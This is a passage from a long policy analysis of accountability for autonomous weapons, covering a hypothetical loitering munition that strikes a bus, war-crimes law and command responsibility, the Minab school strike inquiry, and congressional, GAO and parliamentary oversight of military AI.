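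Evaluators can then fly the same software, without a warhead, over several buses of the same model in similar light. If it flags them on about 2 per cent of passes, its error rate matches the one in the test report for civilian vehicles in general. If it flags them on 60 per cent, the testers missed a weakness. If it never flags them, investigators should look for a hardware fault or a flaw in the re-enactment.

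| Cause | Evidence | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The munition broke its specification, for example by searching outside its square | The maker and the evaluators |
| Misuse | The crew launched after the approval expired, or over terrain the lawyer had excluded | The captain and the commander |
| Foreseeable error | The software flags buses about as often as the test report predicted | The officials who accepted that rate, and the commander who launched into traffic |
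| Unforeseen error | The software flags buses far more often than any test suggested | The evaluators if they were careless, and otherwise perhaps nobody |

SIPRI (2022) suggests that engineers list possible failures during development and classify each one, for example as an accident or an error. An army with such a list would find it harder to call every mistake a malfunction afterwards, but the less predictable the weapon, the harder the list is to write.

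Suppose the inquiry finds that the software worked as it had in the tests and that the order had no expiry time. With two armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones in the square, 69 per cent of the munition's expected targets were civilian. Hitting the bus was a foreseeable error, because the staff could have counted the vehicles again and worked out that the munition was more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than an armoured one.

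The general who orders the inquiry should decide at the start whether it may find fault. International Business Times UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* describes an investigation of an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers. The investigation recommended no discipline, but an official explained that it had examined only the facts, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. It makes sense to hold both types, because witnesses speak more freely to investigators who only want to prevent the next accident. Air forces often separate such safety investigations from those that may lead to punishment.

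### War crimes and the state of mind they require

To convict the brigade commander of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a prohibited act, the required state of mind and a recognised form of involvement, such as committing or ordering the crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) distinguishes causing harm from being legally responsible for it. The commander's order helped to cause the passengers' deaths, but that alone does not make the commander criminally responsible.

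The main treaties define the mental element differently. Additional Protocol I covers certain attacks committed "wilfully" that cause death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, whether or not anyone dies. Article 30 of the statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

| The commander's state of mind | Legal term | Enough under the Rome Statute? | Enough under Protocol I? |
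|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to destroy the bus | Direct intent | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain the munition would hit civilians | Indirect intent | Probably | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk and launched anyway | Recklessness, or its civil-law relative *dolus eventualis* | Probably not | Probably |
| Should have seen the risk but did not | Negligence | No | No |
| Could not have seen the risk | Accident | No | No |

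In the bus case, the commander expected 4 per cent of targets to be wrong and did not know that the traffic had changed, so the commander was negligent at most. If the software had a weakness that no test had revealed, the commander would not even be negligent. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to do things that look like war crimes, such as sinking a cruise ship, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable in such cases.

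The number of munitions launched can affect whether a commander knows that civilians will be harmed. At midday, a commander who launches one munition has a 31 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If the commander launches twelve over separate areas, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that this commander was practically certain of harming civilians. The defence would reply that the commander directed all twelve at tanks and could not have identified in advance any civilian vehicle that would be hit.

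Prosecutors could also call the launch an indiscriminate attack, but SIPRI finds that the crime is poorly defined. Protocol I makes it a crime to launch such an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm, while under the Rome Statute the harm must be "clearly" excessive. Failing to take precautions, such as counting the traffic again, is not a war crime by itself, but a court may treat it as evidence of what the commander intended.

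If an operator watched the munition dive at the bus and did not press its stop button, a court would have to decide whether doing nothing can be a war crime. Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, but the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a similar general rule. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that a crime can seemingly be committed by omission only if the law defines it by its result. Protocol I's definition meets this condition because it requires death or serious injury, which the Rome Statute's does not.

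The operator's state of mind would be hard to prove too. The Asser Institute, summarising an article by the lawyer Marta Bo, reports that operators of such systems would often lack even *dolus eventualis*, because autonomy changes what they perceive and understand. An operator with automation bias may believe that the bus is a troop carrier.

### Why software is not a subordinate

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor committed. Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute word this doctrine of command responsibility differently, but a prosecutor broadly has to prove four things:

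1. A subordinate of the accused committed a crime.
2. The accused had effective control over that subordinate, meaning the actual ability to prevent or punish the crime.
3. The accused knew of the crime or had reason to know.
4. The accused failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to have the subordinate punished.

The munition does not meet the first condition, because software has no intent and so cannot commit a war crime for which its commander could answer. The second condition also fits badly, because the commander cannot give the munition a new order after launch. The army can scrap a software version as punishment, but that will not deter the remaining munitions. Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many people nevertheless see the commander's responsibility as a cure-all. Bo cites Alessandra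 Spadaro's article "A Weapon is No Subordinate".

The doctrine still applies to the people who launch the munition and to their commanders. If the captain had knowingly sent it at a road full of refugees, and the brigade commander had found out and done nothing, the commander could be guilty. A legislature could also create a new offence of failing to control an autonomous weapon.

### Discipline for carelessness

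Military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. In the United States, dereliction of duty includes negligent failures, and negligent homicide requires only simple negligence. If the order had set the approval to expire at six, the captain who launched at half past seven would have disobeyed it. If it set no expiry time, the brigade staff would have to explain why they left it out. A program officer who was never near the battlefield could face the same kind of charge for releasing an untested classifier.

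Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that people overlook administrative accountability, which includes measures short of a trial. An army can remove a commander, block a promotion or withdraw an officer's authority to approve launches. It can do this within days and without proof of intent. But the decision belongs to superiors who may share the blame. After the Patriot incidents of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand, but Central Command disciplined nobody.

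### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for the bus even if no individual is guilty. Its army is a state organ, and Article 4 of the international articles on state responsibility treats an organ's conduct as the state's own. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that this holds whether a human or a machine performed the act. They write about cyber weapons, but the rule applies generally.

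Someone still has to show that the state broke the law. The United States argued at the Geneva talks that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland argued that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, "including due to malfunction". The difference between these positions would matter most if the munition's steering had jammed. In the bus case nothing malfunctioned, and the law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify its target. SIPRI reports that some experts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available. A reasonable commander would be unlikely to rely on a count made before the morning traffic, so the state probably broke its duty to take precautions.

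A state that breaks the law owes reparation, usually money. But the claim normally belongs to the passengers' government, not to their families, and few states let an international court judge how they fight. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) points out that international law gives civilians no remedy of their own for what they lose in war.

The families could sue in a domestic court, where immunities would stop most claims. American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence, but not for claims arising from combat in wartime, events in a foreign country or officials' policy choices. Either of the first two exclusions would defeat a claim over a bus destroyed abroad. The families' own courts would probably have to dismiss the case too. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity in Italian courts for what its forces had done in the Second World War.

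Suing the maker is a little more promising. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, an American military contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government did not. A company that knew its classifier confused buses with troop carriers and did not tell the government would lose this defence. A court might still reject the claim because it arose from combat. Human Rights Watch (2015) concludes that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for individuals involved in using such weapons. The army can choose to offer the families money without admitting fault, but the families cannot demand it.

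### What courts and inquiries have decided

No court is publicly known to have ruled on harm by an autonomous weapon. Bo found in May 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with one, or with any other AI-enabled targeting system. An obvious first case would be the Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 without human involvement. Military inquiries have come closer, because the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode. But the investigators disagreed about whether an officer had ordered the shot, and they did not settle who is responsible when nobody gives the order.

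On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon's inquiry into the strike concerns software and the command chain, though not an autonomous weapon. People had approved the site as a target. The Pentagon has not published the report, but officials involved described it for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

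They also found that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. These staff expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. People familiar with its contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often form their own ideas of what a tool does. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

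The findings on the command chain are more serious. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and staff used Maven to finish in minutes what had once taken hours. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the site before the strike. The officials said that many small decisions led to the strike, rather than a single catastrophic one.

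UN investigators judged the same strike more harshly. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they had reasonable grounds to believe the country had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Their report is not binding, and it attributes the crime to a state. A criminal court would have to convict a person and show what that person knew. The analyst who logged the changes knew about the school but did not launch the strike.

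Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the Pentagon's own report on the Iran school strike until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of early December, no outlet had reported that the Pentagon had released it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosophical form of the problem comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer is responsible for a machine that does not meet its specification. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes can predict what it will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results.

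Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. An office lift that learns traffic patterns, for example, might strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers would not have written the rule that caused this, and nobody in the building could have predicted it. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes, so its makers cannot promise to remove them. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

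Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war, imagining an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and not if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets. Blaming the commander is unfair if the machine itself chose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

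Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to escape a commander's control but not mature enough to deserve punishment. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, because this is the least respect owed to an enemy. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Neither argument fits the example munition well. Its software does not learn in service, and it has no reasons of its own for hitting a bus. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place and whose commander is responsible for the decision to fire. Matthias, however, writes that 97 per cent of lifts performing well is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to decide who is responsible. But people routinely take responsibility for statistical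 risks. A gunner cannot predict where one shell will land, yet is not allowed to fire at a trench beside a hospital if one shell in ten falls 200 metres off.

This suggests a reply to both philosophers, that whoever deploys an unpredictable weapon is responsible for deploying it. The commander chose to launch the munition into morning traffic, and blaming the commander for that decision is not unfair, even though the commander did not control which vehicle it hit. The reply is weaker if the commander could not have known the risk, for instance because the test report left out buses. It also establishes moral blame more easily than criminal guilt, since international courts may not accept recklessness as enough to convict.

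States can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. Bo argues that control over these weapons is spread among programmers, data labelers, testers, commanders and operators, and that the law should take account of this. An army could require one named person to certify the software version, another to confirm that the terrain matches the legal review, and a third to check the age of the traffic count. Investigators of the bus attack would then know whom to question. At Minab, a named person with a duty to pass changes from the analyst's system to the targeting database might have prevented the strike.

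Assigned duties do not cover the case in which everyone does their job properly and the munition still hits a bus. Kevin Jon Heller, the law professor to whom Bo replies, does not consider this case special, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a car for a tank commits no crime either. He also expects autonomous weapons to make fewer such mistakes. Bo answers that the law should not treat the existing gap as inevitable, and that armies too often use the word "mistake" for failures built into their procedures. Both points are fair, though neither helps the families of the bus passengers.

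Crootof proposes that states pay for such harm without proof that anyone was at fault. Domestic law already works this way for some dangerous activities. Whoever chooses to blast with explosives, for example, pays for the damage even after taking every care. Under a system of "war torts", the families would have to show that the munition destroyed the bus, but not why, so they would not need the source code or proof of the commander's state of mind. States would have to agree to this, and those that use the most weapons have the least reason to. Payment also does not condemn anyone, and Human Rights Watch considers condemnation part of what punishment should give victims. The best arrangement would therefore combine payment for every wrong attack with discipline when someone was careless.

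### Whether blame changes conduct beforehand

Human Rights Watch argues that punishing past crimes deters both the offenders and others who learn of the punishment. This threat deters a commander who is tempted to attack a village, but it is less effective at preventing errors, and a law that punishes only intent and knowledge can reward ignorance. A commander who has read a test report showing that a munition confuses buses with troop carriers is in more legal danger than one who hasn't read it. An army can remove that advantage by requiring commanders to sign the test results before their first launch, and by disciplining anyone who launches without having signed.

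Blame can also change the wrong person's behaviour. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which investigators and the public still blamed the pilot, even though automated systems had gradually taken over the flying. If an army punishes only the operator who failed to press the stop button, operators will become more cautious, but the staff who gave them 12 seconds per target will have no reason to change.

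Compulsory payment could influence those earlier decisions. Suppose a state paid $500,000 for each civilian death and the munition killed five people, on average, whenever it hit a civilian vehicle. The expected payment would be about $106,000 for a launch before dawn, when 4 per cent of targets are wrong, and about $769,000, or 15 times the price of the munition, for a launch at midday, when 31 per cent are wrong. An army that had to pay this from its own budget would be more likely to wait for empty roads and to fund better tests. But if the treasury pays and the brigade is charged nothing, the officers who choose the launch time will have no financial reason to wait.

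## Oversight by legislatures and auditors

An army is unlikely to charge its own brigades for wrong attacks unless an outside body, such as a legislature or its auditors, insists. The United States may need such outside pressure because the Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 itself. The Secretary of Defense can rewrite the directive, as President Trump has ordered, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires. The directive therefore constrains a brigade commander much more than it constrains the Pentagon's top officials.

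### What Congress already requires

Congress has so far left the rules on autonomous weapons mostly to the Pentagon and asked it to report what it does. Section 251 of the defence act for 2024 gives the Secretary 30 days to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09. If Hegseth issued an update in secret by the September deadline, the committees should have known by early October.

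Section 1066 of the act for 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the same committees every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Each report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver and those still under review. Committees with that list would know whether any weapon has ever completed the review, which the public does not know.

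Section 1061 of the act for 2026 extended that duty and added legal reviews to three of the items in the yearly reports. It also requires the Secretary to notify the committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a public collection of AI laws, reproduces the text.

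Congress learns of a waiver through the notice but cannot use the notice to stop it. If the Pentagon waived senior review for the example munition on 1 March, the notice could arrive on 31 March, after a brigade launching 20 a day had launched 600. The waiver's "anticipated duration" is only a forecast, and section 1061 sets no penalty for exceeding it.

Both reporting duties also depend on the review continuing to exist. Section 1061 covers any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the duty by renaming its policy, but it could do so by narrowing the review. If an update exempted every loitering munition that attacks vehicles, the example munition would not need an approval or a waiver, and it would probably not appear in the notices or the lists. The committees' only warning would be the notice that the directive had changed. Staff who receive such a notice should compare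 the old and new exemptions line by line.

### The proposals for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put binding rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence act for 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

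The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements for the weapon. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon must also provide enough data for operators to monitor it, and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one repository. The draft would also put the senior review into law and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

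The example munition could not meet these requirements as designed because it has no radio. Even with one, it would have to transmit its records before the dive, and the "logic" in those records might be only a picture and a score.

NOTUS points out that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The draft specifies equipment but not the decision a person has to make. An operator with a stop button and 30 minutes to review 156 flagged objects might satisfy the text without looking properly at any of them.

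Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, added a provision to the same draft. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that it would write Directive 3000.09 into law and so effectively override the rewrite that Trump ordered. They add that it would block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This second claim is too strong if Kelly's provision copies the directive as it stands, because the directive permits weapons that nobody supervises, once senior officials have approved them. In that case, the provision would protect the approval procedure from changes by the executive but still allow everything the procedure permits.

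A separate proposal, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, is more specific about what a person must do. It would require human approval or oversight of these weapons and, for five years, a check of their targets by some means other than AI. It would exempt missile defence.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft, with Kelly's provision | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act |
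|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change the rule | The Pentagon | Congress | Congress |
| What people must be able to do | Exercise appropriate levels of judgment | The same, and also supervise the weapon and end its attack | Approve or oversee |
| Check on the chosen target | None after launch | Records of the data and logic | A check without AI, for five years |
| The example munition as designed | Allowed after senior review | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |

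The third proposal accepts either oversight or a check without AI, so an operator who watches a screen and does nothing may satisfy it. That arrangement failed in the Patriot batteries. The check without AI is the stronger safeguard because a scout who looks at the vehicle through binoculars will not usually share the classifier's mistakes, whereas a second classifier trained on the same pictures might.

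The Senate committee would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to confirm that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress passes the requirement without reversing the cut, the office will lack the staff to do what the law requires.

### Where the 2027 act stood in early December

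None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House of Representatives passed its version of the defence act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In the Senate, a motion to begin debate on the committee's draft failed on 14 July because it needed 60 votes and received 50, with 46 against. Staff from the two armed services committees began negotiating a joint text in September.

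On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that might combine the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) with temporary government funding. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Thune hoped to release the text that weekend because funding would run out on 11 December. Some Democrats wanted a clause cutting off money for the war with Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure that Trump would sign a compromise.

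In November, two law firms listed the main disputes over the act. Neither list included the rules on autonomous weapons, so those rules are probably not delaying the act, though negotiators could still drop them. If Congress passes nothing by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will write new ones. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so a delay might help the provisions that he and Coons wrote.

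### Reports and money

Congress asks for so many reports that it may not read the important ones closely. The Pentagon owed it about 500 in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, or nearly four a day, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael has described loading the papers for a yearly report into an AI tool and having it write a draft that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff work. That is sensible for a routine report, but if AI drafts the section 1066 report from program files, it will repeat any mistake in those files, such as the wrong recording of a weapon as semi-autonomous. Committee staff could check for such mistakes by requesting the exemption records behind a few entries.

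Congress can also withhold money until it gets an answer. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's draft would limit officials' travel funds until the Secretary reports on how the Pentagon buys software. This puts pressure on the people who owe the report without taking anything from the troops. A condition on funding for the weapon itself would be stronger. If the army wanted 1,000 munitions for $50 million, Congress could release $5 million for the first 100 and withhold the rest until the committees had seen test results from farmland.

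Other budget limits are much cruder. The temporary funding law that Trump signed in September generally bars the Pentagon from starting new programs, according to Greenberg Traurig. The law delays new weapons regardless of how carefully they were tested, and it lets programs that already had money continue.

Conditions also work best on money that Congress votes every year. The Pentagon argued that getting the $53.6 billion it wanted for drones through reconciliation would give it more flexibility. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Congress can quickly lose control of reconciliation money. By the end of September 2026, the Pentagon had committed $148.5 billion of the $152.4 billion it received under the last reconciliation law, in 2025. Senate appropriators now propose giving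 the Pentagon group that buys drones an extra $3 billion in the ordinary annual bill. That is far less money, but members could attach new conditions to it each year.

### The audit of October 2026

Auditors can question the people who build a system instead of waiting for their superiors to report. On 14 October 2026, the GAO published the answers it had gathered about military AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, which examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach has six tenets, set out in a 2021 memorandum, and a plan of 64 tasks to put them into practice.

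The GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon, including the armed services and some intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought there were probably more. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports most of the answers and says the survey ran from June to August 2025.

| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
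|---|---|
| Requirements in line with the tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

KJZZ and EconoTimes report the first answer slightly differently. KJZZ reports that the four projects' requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which could mean that they conflicted. EconoTimes reports that no requirement matched the tenets, so the officials may have left the subject out. An omission is easier to repair than a conflict, because a program office can add a monitoring requirement to the next contract.

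The six officials who had identified risks are more reassuring than the four who had not. Some of the projects involve tools that recognise targets automatically, as the example munition's classifier does, and a team that found no risk in such a tool may not have looked thoroughly.

Even if the GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a share of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent among all projects. The audit is better evidence about the central office meant to help these teams. Only three of that office's ten posts were filled, and 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that working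 together could have eased problems they had during that time.

Two of the written answers are particularly relevant to weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, reports a Marine Corps complaint that tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems. It also reports an Air Force complaint that neither the data nor the algorithms behind suppliers' models were transparent. Of these two problems, a ministry can prevent the Air Force's by paying for training data before it signs a contract.

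The GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short to prove anything. More worryingly, officials had already told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. The GAO cannot order them to fill the posts. It asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out two older recommendations: to define who does what on AI, and to set a timetable for identifying its AI staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

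The executive can also change the standard that auditors measure against. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told KJZZ that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy added that Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Under that definition, a supplier's ban on autonomous warfare, like Anthropic's, would count against a project. In August 2025 the Pentagon had also moved the AI office from the deputy secretary to the research under secretary. The office that promotes caution therefore reports to an official, now Michael, who approves autonomous weapons for development and is responsible for delivering weapons.

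None of the ten officials had to run their software for the auditors. An audit like this could reveal that nobody is responsible for noticing that the example munition attacks combine harvesters, but it would not reveal the fault itself.

### Parliamentary inquiries

An inquiry lets legislators question ministers and outside experts in public. The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. Its report that December, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. It also called for a ban on AI in nuclear command and for better procurement.

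The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition, partly because a narrow one could soon go out of date. In November it published its rules for AI in defence, JSP 936, which made more information about approvals public. The inquiry may have encouraged this, but the ministry was already working on the rules.

The missing definition affected the scope of Britain's later promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. The committee had proposed a definition close to the Pentagon's, under which the example munition would count as fully autonomous. The promise would then have ruled out the munition, but under the government's own description it does not clearly do so.

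American legislators may soon ask more questions in public. Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised more public testimony from senior officials and a revived investigations subcommittee. Reed, Coons and Mark Warner, another Democratic senator, wrote in a September letter that agencies seemed to be putting AI adoption ahead of "effective governance". The Pentagon can leave such a letter unanswered, as it did at first with Gallego's, but it is riskier for an official to ignore a committee chair who can subpoena witnesses.

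### Binding law or flexible policy

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on military AI can be outdated within six months because the technology changes so fast. Horowitz says the drafters made the directive adaptable for that reason. A statute could mandate the wrong details. If Congress requires a stop button, engineers may spend their effort on a radio link that an enemy can jam, when a smaller search area would protect more people. Congress might also write rules for munitions but leave out the command software that chooses their targets.

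Supporters of binding law want rules that the officials who write policy cannot change on their own. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to set such rules in the 2027 act. An administration has the most reason to loosen its own rules when it is under pressure in a war, and a directive does not stop it from doing so.

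The argument about speed is strong for technical details but weak for procedure, because a classifier may be obsolete in six months while the question of who must approve it remains. Congress could require by law the senior review, an expiry date for waivers and the reporting of mistaken attacks, and leave error limits and test methods to the Pentagon. It normally passes a defence act every year, so it could correct its mistakes, although the delays of 2026 show that a correction may come late.

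A law would still need someone to enforce it. Kelly voted against the bill that contained the Kelly provision, citing its cost and the lack of transparency shown by Trump's defiance of Congress over the war with Iran. A president who defies Congress over going to war may also ignore its limits on how the war is fought. Congress would then have to resort to withholding money, which it could do only if it knew about the breach.

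### What stays secret

Legislators may read the classified annex to a waiver notice but cannot discuss it in public, so voters cannot judge whether legislators acted on it. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from readers of audit reports. The Pentagon's inspector general found in November 2024 that the department's AI office was late with its AI policy and an implementation plan, but released only a redacted version of the full evaluation. The projects that outsiders cannot see may also be the ones whose staff lack the tools to check them, as the Marine Corps' complaint suggests.

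Some secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is necessary, but an enemy would learn very little from yearly counts of the weapons that officials approved, refused or granted waivers, and of the wrong attacks that investigators confirmed. Congress could require the Pentagon to publish these counts without otherwise changing sections 1061 and 1066. The public could then see whether waivers had begun to outnumber approvals.
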